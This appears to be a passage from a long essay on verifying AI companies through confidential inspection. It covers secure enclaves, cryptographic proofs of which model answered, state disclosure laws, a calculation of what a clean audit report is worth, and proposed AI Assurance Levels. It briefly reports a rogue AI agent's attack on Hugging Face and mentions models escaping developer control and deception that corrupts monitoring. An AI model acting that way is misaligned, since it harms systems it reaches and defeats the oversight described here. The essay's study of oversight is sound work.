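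Developing the method has been expensive. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records a two-year grant of about $10.9 million from Coefficient Giving. Running a test costs much less. Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave services, reports that ordinary use of a model in an Nvidia enclave requires about 5–7% more computation.

Inspecting a model's internals adds more overhead. Tinfoil describes a trial in which the think tank Pour Demain examined the internals of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, across eight chips. The overhead was 33–38%, mostly because of the inspection software and the way it requires the model to run. That is still modest for a test that would otherwise require the developer to give up its weights. For example, an enclave could run a lie detector on a model's hidden layers and release only the detector's results.

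### Proof of which model answered

Testing a model in an enclave does not show the public which model the developer later sells. Huawei's inspectors similarly could not match the code they had read to the equipment in use. One solution is to run the public service in enclaves as well. Another is to prove cryptographically that the service uses the tested model, which does not require trusting the hardware.

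The developer first publishes a commitment, a short value calculated from the model's weights *W* that ties the developer to those weights. When a user sends a prompt *x*, the developer returns the reply *y* and a proof that *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*), where *F* is the calculation the model performs and *r* is the random number that determines which of the likely words it picks. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment without having the weights. If an inspector has confirmed that the weights of the model she tested match the commitment, users know that her report is about the model that answered them.

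Such proofs are hard to produce for large models. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) explains that chatbots calculate with rounded decimal numbers, so the results can vary slightly with how the computer groups its work. A tiny difference can change one word and then every word after it. Solberg therefore replaces *F* with a version that uses only whole numbers and has exactly one right result for each input.

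The proof also uses arithmetic modulo a prime number *p*, in which numbers return to zero when they reach *p*, as hours do on a clock. Solberg uses *p* = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, about 2.1 billion, because computers handle numbers of that size quickly. But some sums inside a large model reach 2³⁰, about half of *p*. A cheat could report a result wrong by exactly *p*, and the arithmetic would not reveal it. The proof must therefore also show that the numbers stay within limits that rule this out.

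In March 2026, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues wrote in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that existing proof systems took hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. In November, Anthropic and several academic partners released FlashProve, which works on a model with 400 billion parameters. Solberg's Sable appeared the same month. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could expose a service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, and could help verify that companies obey limits on the pace of AI development.

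| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400.7 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for each token | Three Qwen models with 30 to 32 billion parameters |
| Cost compared with running the model | 70–95 times | 41–50 times |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What a proof covers | One token by default | The whole reply, including random choices and where it stops |
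| Does it hide the weights? | Yes | No |
| Size of a proof | About 19 megabytes | 111 to 500 megabytes |

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the figure for FlashProve's cost. Most of the rest comes from Solberg, whose system, Sable, competes with FlashProve. FlashProve is better suited to companies that keep their weights private, because each Sable proof leaks a little information and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights. Solberg recommends the current version of Sable for auditors of models whose weights are already public.

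FlashProve leaves more of the reply unchecked. It can check every token, but only with a looser test than whether the token was the model's first choice. It does not verify random choices, and if a provider cuts a reply short, the proof is still valid for the shortened reply. A computer-checked mathematical proof shows that the method is sound, but the software that carries it out has only been tested.

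Both systems also change the model slightly. FlashProve's whole-number version ranked a different next word first than the original did in 7–9% of positions in Anthropic's tests, and Sable's version of its main model did so in about 14%. Sable's versions of the two newer Qwen models stayed within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. An inspector should still test the whole-number version, because the proofs apply to that version.

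*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) removes the need for a separate version. Its system checks that each step of the normal calculation was rounded within permitted limits, so a provider can keep its usual software and random choices. It also hides the provider's secret instructions and the model's private reasoning. An ordinary processor can check one of its eight-megabyte proofs in about a hundredth of a second.

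A proof costs 40 to 95 times as much as the reply it covers, so few providers would want to prove every reply they send. Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, which is affordable for spot checks. An inspector could pick past replies at random and demand proofs for them, if the developer had kept the necessary records. If she has access to the weights, she can rerun the model herself for far less money, although small rounding differences may make the comparison with the original reply inexact.

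### What still depends on people

An enclave keeps the developer's weights hidden from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions hidden from the developer, so neither has to trust the other with this information. This could greatly enlarge the pool of inspectors and make it easier to assign them at random, as in the Gujarat experiment. A second team could also repeat a disputed test without creating another copy of the weights that could be stolen.

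The developer still has to agree to the test. PySyft's approval step protects trade secrets, but it also lets a company reject a question because it fears the answer, unless a contract or law prevents this.

Somebody also has to choose good questions. The lie detectors that performed almost perfectly on familiar lies did badly on new ones, and an enclave would have issued an equally valid attestation for both results. Proving the model's identity is not enough either, since proof that the right Claude model had answered Anthropic's contractors would not have shown that its filters were missing.

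Other faults, such as the error in Anthropic's account of its training, were discovered because METR questioned the company. An employee can mention a problem the inspector had not considered, which an enclave cannot do because it runs only the queries that someone thought to program.

Inspectors must also judge how a company behaves. For example, a program could have confirmed that 1.97 is less than 2, but METR had to decide whether Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" gave readers a fair impression.

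## How confidential inspection compares with other kinds of disclosure

Information about an AI company's models can also reach outsiders without a trusted intermediary. The company can publish it, report it privately to a regulator, or release a model's weights for anyone to download. Researchers can test a product without an invitation, and employees can reveal what they have seen.

| Route | Who learns what | Who verifies it | Secrets exposed | How it fails |
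|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential inspection | The inspector sees what the company agrees to show, and the public reads conclusions | The inspector, usually with no second reader | Few to the public, but the inspector could leak the rest | The inspector misses a problem, is too lenient, or may not publish |
| Publication by the company | Everyone reads what the company chooses or the law requires | Usually nobody with inside access | Whatever the company does not redact | Omissions and flattering wording |
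| Report to a regulator | Officials learn of events that meet a legal definition | Officials, if they have the staff and powers | Few to the public | The company does not report, the definition is too narrow, or officials do not act |
| Release of weights | Anyone can run and study the model | Anyone with the skill and the computers | The weights, permanently | Nobody can recall a dangerous model, and the company's conduct stays hidden |
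| Uninvited testing | The public learns how a product on sale behaves | Other researchers, who can repeat the tests | Very few | Researchers cannot reach unreleased models or internal decisions |
| Whistleblowing | Whoever the employee tells learns what she saw | Journalists, regulators or courts, afterwards | Whatever she takes with her | She stays silent, misunderstands, or loses her job |

The filters missing from Anthropic's contractor platforms show how much these routes differ. Anthropic left the platforms out of its own report. State law does not require a company to report a missing filter as an incident if it has not yet hurt anyone. Access to Claude's weights would not have revealed which filters ran where, and outsiders who tested the public chatbot would have met the normal ones. A contractor might have noticed the model answering questions it should refuse, if she knew this was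 unusual. An inspector could have asked for a list of every place where people used the model and checked the filters in each.

### What California and New York make companies publish

Until recently, publishing safety information was voluntary for American developers. California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, made some of it compulsory, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

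Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, which describes how they decide whether a model has dangerous abilities and what they will do if it does. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, gives the results, and states how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report.

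Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains whom the New York law covers. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large developer is one with yearly revenue above $500 million. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A developer that trains more efficiently could build a dangerous model below the computing threshold.

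The duty to follow the framework is the more important part of these laws. A company that broke a voluntary policy risked embarrassment, whereas California's attorney general can now seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. California's law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it is less clear whether this covers a sentence like Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", which was narrowly accurate.

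Neither California nor New York requires an outside audit, so violations have to be discovered some other way. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The unit gives the state more people to investigate suspected violations but no regular access to the companies' systems.

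Redactions have the same weakness. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) lets a company cut passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. The company must describe and justify each cut as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These rules resemble the criteria METR applied to Anthropic's sabotage reports, except that the company applies them to its own redactions.

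A legal duty to publish reaches companies that would never invite an inspector. It also costs little and leaves developers free to change their methods. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair argument for publication as a minimum, but it does not show that readers should believe what a company publishes.

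### Reports that only officials read

California and New York also require developers to report "critical safety incidents" privately. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours. Both states exempt the reports from their public records laws. From 2027, California must publish anonymised yearly summaries, according to ObjectSecurity's *CA SB 53*.

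Confidential reporting encourages a company to describe an incident fully, including details that would help attackers repeat it. The regulator can also compare incidents across the industry, which an inspector at one company cannot do. But the regulator learns only about incidents that companies recognise as reportable, and the definitions are narrow. In New York, for example, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

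Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the most prominent incident of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agent. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake. A rule that applies only after someone is injured gives officials little chance to learn from near misses, which are probably much more common.

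The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) recommends ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It defends the basic design of SB 53, in which companies choose their own safety practices, disclose the evidence and let public bodies check it, but concedes that California needs stronger evaluators to check that evidence. Two people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, which illustrates how small the pool of experts is.

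An inspector with wide access is more likely than a regulator to notice a near miss or a weak control before anything happens. A regulator can require every covered company to report and can help penalize those that don't. The two would work better together, since the regulator could read the inspector's unredacted findings. But regulators who keep what they know to themselves can let problems continue, as the Federal Reserve did at Silicon Valley Bank.

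### Open weights and uninvited tests

A company that releases a model's weights gives outsiders more technical access than most invited inspectors get. Outsiders can examine the model's internal calculations, remove its safeguards to study the underlying behavior, and repeat one another's experiments without asking permission.

Published weights do not show how the company trained the model, what its staff knew about the dangers, or which more capable models it keeps for itself. Researchers may therefore examine an open model thoroughly without noticing that the company was careless. Release also cannot be undone. If researchers find that an open model can help build a weapon, the developer can publish a safer version, but anyone with bad intentions can keep the old one.

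Researchers who work without a company's invitation test the product it sells, which exposes hardly any secrets. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes this testing as a form of audit that typically takes place after release, with little access to data or models. The paper cites an investigation that found bias against immigrants in a system Rotterdam used to look for welfare fraud. Journalists could show this bias because the city had given them the model and its training data. Private developers would rarely share this much, and Hartmann and colleagues criticize the EU AI Act because, unlike the EU's rules for large platforms, it gives outside researchers no right to data.

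Uninvited testing is often better than confidential inspection for answering questions about how a public product behaves, such as whether a chatbot treats two groups differently. Researchers only need to query the product, and anyone can repeat the test. The main obstacle is that a company can close a researcher's account or sue. Brundage and colleagues want "safe harbors" that protect research done in good faith under recognised rules. Such protection would require developers to reveal much less than an inspection would.

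### Employees who speak out

In 2018 Christopher Wylie, who had worked at Cambridge Analytica, told journalists how the firm had harvested the Facebook profiles of about 50 million people. Federal inquiries followed. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes him as one of the first, and one of the few, technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking non-disclosure agreements. Katyal wants the law to use whistleblowing to counter trade secrecy, which otherwise keeps courts and the public from examining software that may discriminate.

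Unlike inspectors, whistleblowers do not need the company's consent. A leak, for example, revealed the surveillance court's secret interpretation of the law. Whistleblowers can also reveal deception, since someone who altered the company's records knows about the changes, which an inspector working from those records may never discover.

A whistleblower usually sees only part of a company and may misread what she sees. She also decides alone which secrets to expose, and nobody can undo her decision. Many employees who have doubts will say nothing because the personal consequences of speaking out are so severe. Staff silence is therefore very weak evidence that a company is safe, whereas a clean report from a capable inspector is at least some evidence.

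A 2016 US federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. This protection used to be of limited use for AI, because much of what worries people about AI is legal. SB 53 makes it more useful by making it illegal for a company to violate its own published framework.

In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) found that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for its whistleblower protections. The final text protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem may have to rely on California's older labour laws, and a contractor who grades a model's answers may not be protected at all.

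The law also lists whom an employee may tell, including the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not private evaluators. Yet an evaluator is an obvious person to approach, because she understands the technology and has already promised to keep the company's secrets. Adding accredited inspectors to the list would give worried employees an option between staying silent and going to the press.

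### The case for publishing everything

The best argument against confidential inspection comes from computer security, where experts have rejected "security by obscurity" for decades. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces this view to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy steals the system. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it as "The enemy knows the system being used".

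Their reasoning applies beyond ciphers. A flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it, and a determined attacker may find it alone. If the designers have relied on secrecy, they will have wrongly believed they were safe. Publication lets many people look for the flaw, pressures the designers to repair it, and teaches other designers to avoid it. Readers also do not have to trust a gatekeeper the company selected.

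Publishing evidence lets outsiders check it. Giglietto, for example, caught the error in Facebook's dataset by comparing published figures. Levine's objection to appointed examiners does not apply when anyone can examine the evidence. Readers who disagree with an inspector can also use published evidence to reach their own conclusion, which the redactions of November 2026 largely prevented.

Hall and colleagues do not recommend publishing every detail, however. They accept that hiding a design can make an attack harder, and object mainly to relying on secrecy as the chief defence. The usual practice in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the developer privately, waits for a repair, and then publishes. Contracts with AI inspectors could put a similar time limit on confidentiality by giving each redaction an expiry date, after which the company would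 have to justify keeping the material secret.

The analogy with ciphers also fails when a secret can't be replaced. Kerckhoffs would let the enemy have the design because the user could still keep a small, replaceable key. If an attacker learns how to get around a model's safeguards, the developer can often repair them, much as a user can change a key. But if the model's weights or the instructions for a weapon become public, nobody can make them secret again. Publishing a flaw in a web browser lets millions of users install a repair, but someone who wants to misuse an open model won't want to repair it.

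Publishing code also doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who noted that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix it promptly. OpenSSL, the library that Huawei had copied carelessly, contained a serious flaw called Heartbleed for about two years before researchers disclosed it in April 2014. Outsiders might not have found the flaw if the code had been secret, but a paid inspector with a specific assignment might have found it sooner than they did.

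The argument from security has little bearing on trade secrets, because a company's training method may be worth billions to a rival even if publishing it would not weaken security. Whether the public's interest in disclosure outweighs the company's loss is a political question.

Publication is the better choice when secrecy protects neither the public nor a real investment. This is mostly true of inspectors' contracts, the standards they apply, the outline of their tests and the fact that an incident happened. Confidential inspection is easier to defend for model weights, weapon-related results, private conversations and recent training methods.

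### Whether inspection replaces disclosure

Some critics fear that confidential inspection will give companies an excuse to publish less. Hartmann and colleagues warn of "audit washing", in which contracted auditors serve their clients' interests and make a harmful system look respectable. A company could answer every request for evidence by saying that experts have already seen it. When Anthropic refused Liam Byrne's request, for instance, it pointed to its work with Britain's AI Security Institute.

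Confidential inspection adds to disclosure when it makes public material that the company would not otherwise have published. METR's November report did this, since even with its cuts the public learned more from it than from Anthropic. Inspection would replace disclosure if a company stopped publishing test results and offered an inspector's summary instead.

The danger is greater in politics than in any single report, because legislators may see less need for a law if they believe private inspectors are already handling the problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended public information, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection together rather than choosing among them. The report influenced SB 53, but the law does not require outside evaluation.

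Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, as California and New York do, and to have an independent auditor check each year whether they follow them. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only state to require such audits, which start in 2028. Cooley (2026) sees a broader shift from making companies document their safety work to making them show that it operates as intended.

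Here the published framework gives the auditor a specific promise to check, and the audit gives readers a reason to believe the company kept it. The auditor must also receive unredacted versions of what the company has published, as Wilson Sonsini explains, so someone outside the company can see the redacted material.

The Illinois law has two gaps. Each company writes the framework it is audited against, so a vague framework is easy to pass. According to DLA Piper (2026), no state body has an explicit right to read the unredacted audit report, although the company must keep it for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward. An auditor could therefore describe a serious fault in a passage that no official ever reads. Giving the attorney general a right to read the full report would close the second gap without making any secrets public.

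Inspection and publication work best together when the law requires companies to publish a minimum of information, whether or not they admit inspectors. The inspector can then concentrate on what the minimum leaves out and on whether the published information gives a fair impression.

### What a clean report is worth

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on the inspector's freedom to publish.

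Let *p* be the probability that a company has a serious problem, *d* the probability that the inspector finds the problem if it exists, and *r* the probability that she can report it once she has found it. A clean report appears in two situations. Either there is no problem, which has probability 1 − *p*, or there is one that she did not find or could not report, which has probability *p*(1 − *dr*). The two add up to 1 − *pdr*. The chance that a problem exists despite a clean report is therefore

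*p*(1 − *dr*) / (1 − *pdr*).

Suppose that *p* is 10% and *d* is 80%, and that inspectors examine 1,000 such companies.

| | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with a serious problem | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Problems the inspectors find | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Problems they report | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Clean reports | 920 | 960 | 1,000 |
| Clean reports that hide a problem | 20 | 60 | 100 |
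| Chance of a problem despite a clean report | 2.2% | 6.3% | 10% |

If inspectors can publish everything, a clean report cuts the reader's estimate of the risk from 10% to 2.2%. If they can report only half of what they find, the estimate after a clean report is almost three times as high. If the company can block every bad finding, the reader learns nothing from a clean report, however good the inspectors are.

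The formula depends on *d* and *r* only through their product, so restrictions on publication can cancel the benefit of better access. An inspector who finds 95% of problems but can report only half of them leaves a risk of 5.5%, slightly more than the 5.3% left by one who finds 50% and can report them all. A company that offers deep access but keeps a broad right to redact may therefore give the public no more assurance than one that offers modest access and keeps no such right.

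A right to mention redactions recovers much of the loss. Suppose *r* is 0.5, but the inspector adds a note that the cuts affected her conclusions whenever the company removes a serious finding, and harmless cuts lead to the same note in 20% of the cases where she found nothing. A reader can then put the risk back at 2.2% if there is no note, but should put it at about 20%, double the starting figure, if there is one. This is why METR's right to tell readers whether its findings depend on redacted material is valuable, and why a veto or a silent withdrawal is worse than a redaction. Brundage and colleagues similarly advise auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason.

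The calculation simplifies by treating a problem as either present or absent and by assuming that inspectors never raise false alarms. It also assumes that *r* is the same for every problem, but a company has the most reason to suppress the worst ones. Companies that expect to fail may refuse inspection, so those that accept may have a lower *p* than the rest.

The largest omission is that inspection can reduce *p* itself. Factories in Gujarat polluted less when auditors became honest, and Huawei repaired flaws that its inspectors reported privately. An inspector who is not allowed to publish anything can still make the public safer if the company, its board or a regulator acts on her findings, though the public would have no way to know that this had happened.

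### The four AI Assurance Levels

The probability of finding a problem depends on how thorough an inspection is, so readers need a way to compare inspections. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors get | What they can detect | What they can miss |
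|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, its chain of thought, and limited internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the company's documents | Differences between documents and practice; any concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of logs, records of computing use, past incidents, and interviews across several teams | Negligence, and selective reporting of favourable tests | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; skilled fraud |
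| AAL-3, high | Several years; up to several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced visits by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

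The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It said auditors might be ready for AAL-3 by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. AAL-4 borrows from arms control because the United States and China might need something like it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

At AAL-2 and above, auditors must confirm that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed. Huawei's evaluation centre, which had access to the source code and a decade of experience, would mostly have failed to meet this requirement.

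The scale describes how confident the auditor can be, not how much the public is allowed to read. For example, an AAL-3 audit would have a high *d* but an *r* of zero if only the company's board saw the report.

The published terms of the Anthropic and OpenAI arrangements are only detailed enough to place them roughly. METR's November assessment of Anthropic falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Its length and its use of interviews and sensitive records are typical of AAL-2. But at that level auditors should rely mainly on direct evidence and repeat a sample of the company's tests, whereas METR relied on Anthropic's scores for unreleased models.

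The terms Anthropic announced in October could support AAL-2 if METR uses its access to rerun internal tests and to check which models and safeguards are in use. METR also nearly meets AAL-3's requirement that auditors take no payment from the company, since it receives only free tokens. The other AAL-3 requirements are further off, because Anthropic has not announced that METR may examine any system or decision it chooses, or that an outside body will read its unredacted reports.

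OpenAI's pilot is harder to place on the AAL scale because it consists of separate assignments. Transluce's short pilot fits AAL-1, although Transluce will read some material typical of AAL-2. Apollo Research has enough time for AAL-2, but its assignment restricts the subject and the interviews. METR's first assignment is also narrow, and the scale hardly applies to Goodfire's work for OpenAI's own researchers.

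Together the four assessors may learn more about OpenAI than any one team could. But an AAL-2 audit has a lead auditor who coordinates the specialists and takes responsibility for the conclusion, and OpenAI has not announced one.
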